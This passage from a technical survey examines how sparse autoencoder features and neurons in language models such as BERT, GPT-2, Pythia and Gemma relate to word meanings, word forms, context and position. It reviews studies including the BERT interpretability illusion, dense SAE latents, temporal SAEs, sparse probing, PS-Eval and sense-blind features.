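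| Total | 254 | 445 | 301 | 1,000 |

The feature fires far more often on fruit words than on legal words, but its twenty strongest activations all fall on legal words, so a display of only those twenty would suggest the label "law". Fruit words also account for more of the total activation. If we count each firing at the middle of its range, they contribute 1,235 of the 2,800 units, and legal words contribute 1,138.

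Twenty firings drawn at random would include some fruit words, but about nine of the twenty would come from the lowest range, where most words belong to neither group. Drawing four from each range instead gives an average of 10.5 legal words, 6.5 fruit words and 3 others. This sample overrepresents the rare strong activations, so estimating how common each kind of word is requires weighting each range by its number of firings.

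A weak response can have causes other than a second meaning. Interference can produce weak responses, and absorption can weaken a feature's response to its own concept. The responses to the 250 assorted words in the lowest range may be only interference. The fruit words are harder to explain that way, because they make up more than half of the firings between 4 and 6.

Cunningham and colleagues did this kind of count for the apostrophe feature described earlier, number 556 in their dictionary, and for the stream coordinate they compared it with. At weaker activations, the feature also fired on other punctuation marks. Apostrophes made up a large share of the coordinate's top activation range but very little of its middle and lower ranges. A list of top examples would have made the feature and the coordinate look much more alike than they are.

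Cunningham and colleagues found their feature by looking for one that fired at the last apostrophe of a short test sentence, so their example shows that such a clean feature exists, but not how common such features are. Counting firings by token also works only for features that fire on a small set of tokens, such as the ones they found for full stops, "the" and line breaks. A feature for sarcasm would fire on thousands of different tokens, and the count would show no pattern.

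### The same direction in different texts

Even a sample from every range will miss a meaning that the corpus doesn't contain. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading a single corpus can be. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, reads a whole sentence at once, so its attention carries information backwards as well as forwards. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they took the last layer's vector at a marker that BERT places before the text. They then ranked the sentences by single coordinates of that vector.

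For coordinate 221, the highest-activating Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The highest-activating sentences in the question-answering dataset began with dates, and those in the novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each list suggested a clear but different label.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for coordinates and in 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. On average, a coordinate showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions. Nobody had trained these directions to represent anything, so a coherent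 list of top examples is weak evidence that a direction represents a concept.

Part of the explanation is that sentences with similar content lie close together in BERT's vector space, and each source occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. For example, suppose one source lies around (10, 0) in a plane and another around (0, 10). Sentences at (12, 1) and (1, 12) both score 13 along the direction (1, 1), so each would top the list for its own source even though the two have little in common.

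The 1% of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the others also filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left them out. The results depended on the annotators too, since one found about three times as many patterns per direction as another.

In the same paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues also examined the whole range of activations. They divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In 1.6% of pairs, the word's frequency rose steadily in all four sources or fell steadily in all four, which would happen by chance in about one pair in a hundred million. Some coordinates therefore have a consistent relationship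 with word frequency across all four sources, but top-ten lists are a poor way to find it.

These results concern whole sentences and directions that no SAE had learned, so they don't show how often an SAE feature seems to change meaning between corpora, but they do give a reason to check. Someone who studied the invented feature above only in court reports would see hardly any examples involving fruit.

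### Words, neighbours and patterns

The words that activate a feature may share a place in a pattern instead of a meaning. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, found many such cases in an early dictionary for BERT. They learned a single dictionary for the vectors of all twelve layers and described each vector as a weighted sum of a few entries. Entries strongest in the early layers usually followed one word in one sense, such as "mind" as a noun or "park" as a surname, and a test on the word "left" supported this reading for one of them. There were exceptions even among the strongest examples, such as an entry for "light" in the sense of illumination that also responded to a "light-brown" car.

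Entries that were strongest in later layers tended to respond to phrases and sentence patterns. One responded to nouns in a list, and its top examples came from a list of animals and a list that included boxing, geography and jazz. Comparing the words "weasels" and "jazz" alone would show no connection, because they are related only by being items in a list.

Another entry responded to a measurement followed by its conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". Yun and colleagues counted how many of its 200 strongest activations at each of four layers fitted this pattern. None did at layers 4 and 6, where numbers and parentheses seemed enough to activate it. The share was 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. The direction was the same at every layer, but its apparent meaning changed. The percentages cover only the strongest activations, so they don't show which text produced the weaker ones.

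An early SAE for a small Pythia model, from 2023, showed a similar pattern. Most of its features followed a single word or a few related words, but one fired on the word after "and". In a text containing "salt and vinegar" and "law and order", such a feature would fire on "vinegar" and "order". It looks polysemantic until one also reads the word before each of these, which suggests a simple description. That description may be incomplete, because removing the word before "and" sometimes also changed the activation.

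### Counting words and features together

Reading examples becomes impractical with thousands of features, but two proportions can summarise how closely a feature is associated with a token. The first is the share of the token's occurrences on which the feature fires, and the second is the share of the feature's firings that fall on the token. If "judge" occurs 300 times in a corpus and a feature fires on 270 of those occurrences, the first share is 0.9. If the feature fires 1,000 times in total, the second is 0.27.

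Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Concepts*, used these shares to study SAE-SPLADE, a search model that indexes documents by SAE features. They chose the following thresholds by rule of thumb.

| Label for the pair | Share of the token's occurrences that fire the feature | Share of the feature's firings that fall on the token | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | at least 0.6 | at least 0.6 | "February" |
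| Synonymy | at least 0.6 | at most 0.4 | "soup" and "sauce" |
| Polysemy | at most 0.4 | at least 0.6 | "bank" |

They ignored tokens and features with fewer than five occurrences, and pairs in which either share was below 0.1. They also dropped pairs whose overlap a statistical test could not distinguish from chance. They apply the label "polysemy" to a word, rather than a feature, when the word's occurrences are divided among several features.

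Words can meet the thresholds for "synonymy" without being related in meaning. Suppose the feature that fires on 270 of 300 occurrences of "judge" also fires on 380 of 400 occurrences of "orange". The shares for "orange" are 0.95 and 0.38, so both words count as synonyms by these thresholds, just as "soup" and "sauce" do for a cooking feature. The shares show only that the feature covers both words, so a person has to decide whether they are related.

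The lower limit of 0.1 also removes features that depend on context. A feature for the word after "and" fires on "vinegar" only some of the time, and "vinegar" accounts for a tiny fraction of its firings. A table of word shares might therefore omit the feature, even though it has a simple explanation.

The remaining cases can be hard to judge, as "spring" and "bank" show. For "spring", one feature covered the season and another covered both Bonita Springs, a place in Florida, and the box springs of a mattress. For "bank", four features covered financial institutions and a fifth covered both a person named Banks and the Outer Banks, a group of islands. The two features with mixed meanings may be polysemantic, but the word ends in "s" in all of their examples, so they may simply follow the spelling.

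Zong and colleagues counted whole documents instead of token positions, so a feature for courts could appear to go with "lawyer" merely because both were present somewhere in the same document. They also treated a word as present whenever an older search model gave it any weight, and that model can give weight to related words that aren't in the text. The thresholds can be applied to individual tokens, but these counts are weak evidence of how often a feature fires at a particular word.

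### Features that fire throughout a sentence

Some features fire on several words in almost every sentence. Researchers call a feature dense if it fires on roughly a tenth of tokens or more, and they have disagreed about whether dense features are an artifact of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied this question using Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025).

They first tested whether dense features come from the model's vectors. They took the dense features from an SAE for the last layer and found the subspace they span, meaning all the vectors one can build by adding multiples of the features' vectors. They removed the part of every residual stream vector that lies in this subspace. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features still appeared.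 They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not make dense features disappear. Dense features thus seem to reflect something in the residual stream, although this alone doesn't show that each one has a meaning.

Many dense features come in opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues gave each feature *i* the score

*s*ᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) · cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ)

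where *e* is an encoder vector and *d* a decoder vector. If two features point in exactly opposite directions, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The likely reason is that an SAE activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent both ends of one line. If the stream measures 3 along the line at one token and −2 at another, then, ignoring biases, one feature has activations 3 and 0 and its partner has activations 0 and 2. Anyone who labels the two separately is trying to explain two sets of words when there is really one quantity that rises and falls.

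Sun and colleagues identified the following kinds of dense feature.

| Kind | What the activation follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
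| Context-binding | Which of the text's main subjects is under discussion | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model's prediction is | Over 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in the ten directions that affect next-token scores least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of possible next tokens | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it raises or lowers most share an initial |
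| Principal component | The direction in which the vectors vary most | Cosine with that direction above 0.75 |

A feature for meaningful words would highlight "judge", "peeled" and "orange" in "The judge peeled an orange". Sun and colleagues found such a feature at layer 2, and its opposite fired on proper names and on words like "the" and "in". Features that track position in a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10. One paragraph feature did not change when Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks, so it seems to follow real paragraph boundaries rather than the line breaks that usually mark them. Both kinds of feature can respond to many unrelated words in every sentence for a single reason.

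For some features, the highlighted words give almost no clue to why the feature fires on them. One alphabet feature in the last layer fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 next tokens it affected most began with R. Alphabet features made up a fifth of all dense features in that layer.

Nullspace features are even harder to interpret from text. One pair closely tracked the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the scaling factor in the model's final normalisation, so this direction seems to adjust the model's confidence through that step. Other nullspace features had little effect on entropy, and their function is unclear.

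The meaning of a context-binding feature may depend on the text. In one text, a feature at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite fired on passages about the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues had a language model describe such features from examples. Its descriptions were specific when the examples came from a single text, such as references to a particular series of books, but became vague when the examples came from several texts.

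Sun and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They had Gemma continue a text while they pushed its stream vector towards one feature of a pair or the other. They used another language model to judge whether the continuation resembled the passages where the first feature had fired or those where the second had. For several pairs, most of the changes went the expected way. For the casino pair, the result was inconclusive in 4% of cases when the passages came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts.

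Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction may work like a computer register, holding whatever subject is current. If they are right, sampling from many texts, which is the remedy for the BERT illusion, would make the feature look polysemantic even though it has one consistent function. They cannot rule out that the direction instead stands for some abstract property that nobody has recognised.

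More than half of the dense features fit none of these kinds. Sun and colleagues think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of ordinary sparse concepts. Even a meaningful dense feature may combine two real quantities, because when both are present at nearly every token, mixing them adds little to the SAE's loss. Sun and colleagues had trouble separating sentence position from paragraph position, for example. They also found opposite pairs in GPT-2, but studied the kinds of feature mainly in one model.

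### Different layers for different words

A display of one layer may miss some of the words that activate a direction. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the vectors from every layer to follow the same feature through the model. For a given token, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. They had expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active, since each layer only adds to the residual stream.

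Suppose a feature fires on "judge" only at layer 3 and on "orange" only at layer 9. The variance of the layer is zero for either word alone, but when the two words are weighted equally, the mean layer is 6 and the variance is 9. Lawson and colleagues calculated such variances over 10 million tokens, weighting each layer by the feature's activation there. On average, a feature's variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance across all tokens. The variance across tokens was 54% to 88% of the total variance over all features. The models included several sizes of Pythia as well as GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

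In the invented case, someone who looked only at layer 3 would conclude that the feature responds to "judge" and not to "orange". Differences between layers also matter for interpreting Yun and colleagues' dictionary, in which an entry's average strength changed smoothly from layer to layer. They averaged the 1,000 largest activations at each layer, and these could come from different tokens. An entry can therefore seem to persist through the model even if it is active at only a few layers for any one token.

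The model might also change the directions it uses from layer to layer, and the same SAE feature would then mean different things at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by translating each layer's vectors into a form closer to that of the last layer. The spread across tokens fell, and the spread for a single token rose relative to it, but the overall pattern remained. The correction is only approximate, so a feature that fires on two words at two different layers may still do so because the model's directions changed between those layers.

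### SAEs that use word order

The standard SAE loss treats each token's vector separately, so it does not depend on whether "judge" and "orange" came from the same sentence. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that this biases SAEs towards features for local patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. In their example sentence, about how photosynthesis turns sunlight into energy, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words like "plants".

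Their temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for information that should persist. Training rewards these features for reconstructing each vector as well as they can on their own, and the remaining features fill in what they miss. A further term rewards the persistent features for having similar activations at neighbouring tokens. Let *z*ᵢ be their activations at a token from text *i*, and *y*ᵢ their activations at the token just before it. The added loss for that token is

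−ln [ exp(cos(*z*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*z*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)) ]

plus a similar term with the roles of *z* and *y* exchanged. The sum runs over all the texts in the training batch. With two texts, a cosine of 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts gives a loss of 0.37. If the features had the same activations everywhere, both cosines would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The features therefore have to remain stable within a text and still differ between texts.

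Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. They measured smoothness as each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's own vector. In Gemma, this averaged 0.10 for the persistent features and 0.15 for the corresponding features of an SAE with the same 20% split but no reward for similarity between neighbours. The temporal SAE reconstructed the vectors about as well as the other SAEs. Linear probes identified the subject of a text more accurately from the temporal SAE's features, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

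Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and a Wikipedia article about *Animal Farm*, and plotted the eight most active features. Most switched on or off at the boundaries between texts, but some continued to fire in later texts. They suggest that the model may have retained information from the earlier text. A feature that fires on biology and then on algebra may therefore have a single meaning and remain active after the subject changes.

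What a temporal SAE's features respond to depends partly on how the researcher sets up the training loss. Bhalla and colleagues tried comparing each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens earlier, instead of with its immediate neighbour. Probe accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying which passage a token came from and fell by 0.10 for identifying its part of speech. A feature may therefore stay active through a whole sentence because the model represents the sentence's topic, or because the loss favoured features that stay active.

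*Priors in Time* (2025) argues that standard SAEs wrongly assume every token can be explained by about the same number of concepts, when concepts can accumulate as a text goes on. Its method uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of the current vector, and describes only the rest with sparse features. At "orange", these features would represent what the word adds to "The judge peeled an". *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticises this method and the temporal SAE for deciding in advance which part of the dictionary will carry persistent information. It instead learns a separate timescale for each feature. It also reports that past feature activations helped reconstruct later vectors only when the text was in its natural order, which suggests that the order contains information a standard SAE ignores.

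A signal that is stable over time does not necessarily reflect meaning, however. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that a repeated word can also produce a stable signal, and that a contrast can matter to the meaning even when the context makes it predictable. It proposes experiments that independently vary the continuity of meaning, the repetition of words and the amount of new information. These tend to change together in ordinary text. For example, a recipe about fruit will probably keep using the word "fruit", so a feature that stays active throughout could be following either the subject or the word.

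## Controlled tests with words of known meaning

In ordinary text, a word, its meaning and its surroundings all vary at once. A researcher who chooses the sentences can vary each separately and know in advance whether two occurrences share a word form, a meaning, both or neither. Suppose an SAE feature fires on "orange" in "She peeled an orange". The table gives one comparison of each kind.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
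|---|---|---|
| Same word | "orange" in "He squeezed an orange" | "orange" in "He wore an orange coat" |
| Different word | "tangerine" in "He squeezed a tangerine" | "window" in "He opened a window" |

A feature for the fruit should fire in the left column, and a feature for the word should fire in the top row. A feature for nouns should fire everywhere except on the orange coat, where "orange" is an adjective. But a controlled test can only detect meanings that its sentences include. None of these sentences mentions a court, so a feature for both courts and fruit would behave exactly like a feature for fruit alone.

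The sentence must also reveal the word's meaning early enough. In "The orange was juicy", most language models process "orange" without any information from "juicy", which comes later. If a feature responds the same way to this "orange" and to the colour word, the model may have lacked the information to tell them apart.

### The word "left"

Yun and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on a dictionary they learned for BERT. At layer 4, the examples that most strongly activated one entry all used "left" to mean departed. To check whether the entry responded to this sense, they collected every sentence containing "left" from the Brown corpus, where human annotators marked each word's part of speech. They then compared the entry's activation on "left" as a verb with its activation on all other uses.

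At layer 0, the two averages were the same. By layer 2 the verb produced higher activations, although the strongest examples still included the nickname "Lefty" and "what was left of this tropical depression". At layer 4, a single threshold on the activation nearly separated the verb from the rest.

They measured this separation by precision (the share of the occurrences classed as verbs that really are verbs) and recall (the share of the real verbs that the classifier finds). The F1 score combines the two:

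F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that used only the entry's activation had a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 95.8%, for an F1 of 96.5. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger scored 94.1. The lead over BERT is too small to mean much, and the classifier only had to handle one word. Still, the dictionary learned this direction without labels.

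This test labels each use of "left" by part of speech rather than by meaning. "He left America" and "left to starve" both count as verbs, and the left hand and the left wing of a party are both in the other group. The test also covers only the top row of the table, so it can't show whether the entry responds to "departed" or to some unrelated word.

### How few units carry a concept

Sparse probing applies the same idea to many concepts at once. A sparse probe is a linear probe that may use at most *k* units, such as neurons or features. Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models for more than 100 concepts. They first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. From these they chose the best *k*, fitted a weighted sum, and measured its F1 score on new data. If a probe with one neuron does as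 well as a probe with a few hundred, that neuron may be largely dedicated to the concept.

Some comparisons hold the word constant. One neuron in Pythia-1B fired on "return" in code written in Go, but not in code written in other programming languages. Many single neurons almost perfectly separated compound words such as "social security" from cases where only one of the two words appeared.

On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia-70m responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and when Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations were on a piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The controlled test had correctly shown that such neurons distinguish a phrase from its parts, but it did not measure their responses to other phrases.

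Three neurons each responded to "social security" and to other text, but together they could identify the phrase because the other text differed for each neuron. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 3 on "social security" and 5 on a different phrase that doesn't activate the other two. Their activations sum to 9 on "social security" and 5 on each of the other phrases. The direction that adds these polysemantic neurons together can therefore have a single meaning.

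A high score can also come from negative examples that are too easy. Gurnee and colleagues probed for titles of scientific papers and found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they hardly affected the score.

When a probe does badly with one neuron and well with several, superposition is only one possible reason. A probe for athletes may need several neurons because the model has a separate neuron for each sport. Then only one should fire for any given athlete, whereas superposition should make several fire together.

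Researchers now use the same test on SAE features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how well probes of this kind classify text in 113 labelled datasets, using an SAE with about 65,000 features for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy was 0.763 with one feature and 0.800 with five. Changing the random seed shifted these figures by only about 0.002. Chanin found the test the most reliable of the SAE quality measures in the audit, although it could barely distinguish variants of the same SAE design. A moderate score with one feature doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the SAE. Chanin gives the example of a model that represents capital L and lowercase l separately, so that identifying the letter L takes two features.

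In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that represent the 17 standard parts of speech in a late layer of Llama-3-8B. For each part of speech, they fitted a probe, ranked the features by their weight in it, and counted how many top-ranked features they needed for 95% of the relevant words to activate at least one. Together, the 17 groups contained 498 of about 130,000 features. A classifier using only these 498 was right 87% of the time, compared with 88% for one using all the features.

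On new text, most groups fired on at least 95% of their own words, but they also fired on many others. The average score was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means that only the matching group fires on a word and 0.06 means that all groups fire equally often. The noun and verb groups overlapped on words like "drink", which can be either.

Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random part of speech to check whether the probe had merely memorised words. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.54, and they concluded that word identity plays a minor role. But a probe on the model's initial embeddings, which contain no information about context, also had an accuracy of 0.88, so knowing the word is enough to reach that figure. The test therefore can't distinguish features for grammatical categories from collections of features for particular words. Bondielli and colleagues accept this for small classes such as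 determiners, where a few features for "the" and "a" would suffice. Words like "drink" or "left" would give a clearer answer, because their form stays the same while their category changes.

### One word, two meanings, every layer

A feature can separate two meanings of a word only if the vectors at that word differ. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measured this difference in the residual streams of three models. For each model, it used more than 150 pairs of sentences in which the same word had unrelated meanings, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". The difference was calculated as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so 0 means they point in the same direction.

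| Model and comparison | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, two meanings | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, two meanings | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, two meanings | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentence | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

In all three models, the vectors were farthest apart in the middle layers, but the next-word predictions kept diverging until the last layers. The late vectors therefore still contain the difference that matters for prediction, although the angle between them is smaller. An SAE trained on a late layer could have features that separate the two meanings even if the vectors are fairly similar overall.

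The last row is a control that compares a word with itself in sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where the word's meaning stays the same but the order changes. The distances are much smaller, so word order can't explain the results. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences about bears and grief share almost none, so some of the extra distance may come from the surrounding words rather than the change in meaning. Comparing a word used with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences would have measured this.

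Some of the pairs also clarify the word's meaning only after the word itself. One of Scott and colleagues' examples pairs "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". At "bank", the models have processed only "The bank" or "I need to go to the bank", so the vector can't contain anything from "river" or "deposit". The pairs had to produce different predictions for the next word, but these two openings could do that even if "bank" had the same meaning in both.

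### PS-Eval

PS-Eval tests whether an SAE separates the meanings of a word. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built it from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs, as with the "space" between someone's teeth and an open "space" in the jungle, and different meanings in the other half, as with the "space" between teeth and outer "space". For each sentence, they find the SAE feature with the highest activation at the target word. They then sort the pairs into four cells, by whether the word's meaning is the same in both sentences and whether the top feature is the same.

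| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different top feature | False negative | True negative |

Precision, recall and F1 follow from these counts as before. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features.

Most of the tests used SAEs for layer 4 of GPT-2 small. Minegishi and colleagues compared SAEs that used plain ReLU, TopK (which keeps the *K* largest activations) and JumpReLU (which sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged). ReLU had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. They concluded that the newer designs, which reconstruct vectors better for a given number of active features, don't necessarily separate meanings better.

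The order looks different when compared with two simple rules that ignore meaning. The specificities and ReLU's precision in the table below are calculated from the figures that Minegishi and colleagues published.

| SAE or rule | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.903 | 0.66 | 0.762 | 0.53 |
| JumpReLU, best variant | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.005 |
| TopK, *K* = 384 | 0.620 | 0.694 | 0.655 | 0.73 |
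| Always the same top feature | 1 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0 |
| A random top feature each time | about 0 | 0.50 | about 0 | about 1 |

The JumpReLU SAE got the same F1 score as a rule that gives every word the same top feature. Its figures imply that it separated only about 3 of the 556 pairs with different meanings. TopK had a slightly lower F1 score but separated nearly three quarters of these pairs. F1 ignores true negatives, which in this test are the successful separations. If we instead measure the share of all pairs classified correctly, TopK gets about 67% and JumpReLU 50%. ReLU leads on both measures.

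None of these SAEs was very sparse. The ReLU version had 531 active features per token, although the model's residual stream has only 768 dimensions, and *K* was at least 96. The ranking may not hold for SAEs with a few dozen active features per token.

Accuracy also varied with dictionary size. At layer 4, it rose from 0.60 when the SAE had 8 times as many features as the stream has dimensions to 0.67 at 64 times, then fell to 0.66 at 128 times. Minegishi and colleagues infer that there is a best size. At layer 6, however, accuracy was still rising at 128 times, from 0.655 to 0.669. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because the ReLU row above implies an accuracy of 0.72 for an SAE that scored 0.66 in the size test.

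Specificity improved from about layer 6 onwards and was higher for SAEs trained on attention outputs than for those trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues take this as evidence that attention helps to separate meanings, which is plausible because only attention can bring in context from other words. But they also point out that choosing features at random gives the highest specificity, and the attention SAE had a lower F1 than the other two. Its top feature may have changed more often between sentences whether or not the meaning changed.

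Published SAEs for other models did little better than chance. The top feature of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B was the same in 74% of the pairs with the same meaning and in 70% of the pairs with different meanings. For Pythia-70m, the figures were 72% and 68%. The published SAE for GPT-2 did better, at 94% and 62%. One possible reason for the poor results is that the strongest feature at many tokens is a dense one unrelated to the word's meaning.

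Minegishi and colleagues recognise that the top feature may not concern meaning. In one of their examples, "ball" means a dance, and the three output tokens that the top feature promotes most are "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". This feature seems to follow the spelling. When "ball" means an object used in games, the top feature promotes "handler" and "player". PS-Eval counts the pair as a success because the features differ, although only one of them has an obvious link to the meaning. The opposite error is possible if a narrower feature absorbs one use of a word, because the top feature can then change while the meaning stays the same.

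### Word form against meaning

PS-Eval always repeats the same word, so it can't compare the effect of a shared form with that of a shared meaning. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) used all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning. They suspected that many neurons classed as polysemantic respond to a word such as "bank", whatever it means.

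The researchers took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings from SemCor, a collection of texts annotated with the dictionary sense of each word. They used synonyms, available for 251 of the 407, as pairs of different words with the same meaning. They recorded the activations of all neurons in an MLP block at the target word, then calculated the cosine similarity between the activations for pairs of occurrences.

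Activations were most similar on average for the same word with the same meaning, followed by the same word with different meanings, different words with the same meaning, and different words with different meanings. This order held on average in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Sharing a form therefore made activations more alike than sharing a meaning did. The same was true of modern Wikipedia text, in a test of three of the models with 20 nouns.

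To measure the advantage, they defined a lexical ratio:

*R* = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Suppose the four average similarities, in the order given above, are 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Then *R* is (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.20), or 0.5.

If form adds an amount *F* to the similarity and meaning adds an amount *M*, then *R* = (*F* − *M*)/(*F* + *M*), and form's share of the similarity is (1 + *R*)/2. In the example, *F* is 0.3 and *M* is 0.1, so *R* is 0.5 and form contributes three quarters of the similarity, not half. A ratio of zero means that form and meaning contribute equally. In GPT-2, *R* fell from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last, so form's share fell from 87% to about 65%.

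This share is probably somewhat too high. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so the comparison understates the effect of a shared meaning. In GPT-2 and other models that process text from left to right, the words that determine the target's meaning may also come after it. BERT can use words after the target, and its ratio fell further, to 0.21.

Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated *R* for the token embeddings alone, to show that the models do more than pass on the similarity already present there. They said a higher ratio in the MLP neurons would indicate an effect that was not simply inherited. The embedding ratios ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

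| Model | Embeddings | First layer | Lowest later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| BERT-base | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

The ratio exceeded the baseline only at the first layer, and only in six of the eight models with a baseline. In GPT-2 it had fallen to 0.629 by the second layer. By Ait Hou and Hwa's criterion, there is no evidence in the deeper layers of anything beyond an inherited signal that fades as the model adds context. Their warning is still valid, because an inherited signal can mislead someone who counts polysemantic neurons, but their claim that the models amplify the effect applies to one layer at most.

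Applying these ratios to the residual stream requires an inference, because Ait Hou and Hwa did not measure the four conditions on the stream itself, and Scott and colleagues, who did use the stream, had no synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa did find the same order of similarities in the outputs of attention heads, which the stream also includes. It would be surprising if the stream contained less information about the word form than its parts do.

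### Sense-blind features

Ait Hou and Hwa also examined SAEs trained on the residual stream. For each word and feature, they compared the feature's activations on the word's two meanings using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within each meaning. If a feature averages 4.0 on the financial "bank" and 3.8 on the river "bank", with a spread of 1, *d* is 0.2. They called a feature "sense-blind" for a word if it fired in both meanings and *d* was below 0.5.

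In GPT-2, 18% to 33% of the features active on a word were sense-blind, depending on the layer and the SAE. In Pythia-410m, the range was 19% to 36%. The shares of sense-blind features were about the same in a GPT-2 SAE with 128,000 features as in one with 32,000. If the SAE had merged meanings because its dictionary was too small, the larger one should have separated more of them.

The threshold makes these counts imprecise. With about ten sentences per meaning, *d* has a standard error of roughly 0.45. A feature with a true *d* of 0.8, usually considered a large effect, would fall below the 0.5 threshold about a quarter of the time. A feature that doesn't distinguish between meanings can also exceed the threshold by chance.

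A sense-blind feature does not necessarily combine two meanings. Features for the word "bank", for nouns, or for the start of a sentence would all be sense-blind. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that such features may be useful, and argue only that nobody should count them as evidence of superposition.

Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is feature 5132 in the smaller GPT-2 SAE at layer 8. It was sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". Its automated description on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The feature fired on 47.5% of all inputs, which they rightly consider incompatible with such a narrow description. They conclude that the feature encodes word form.

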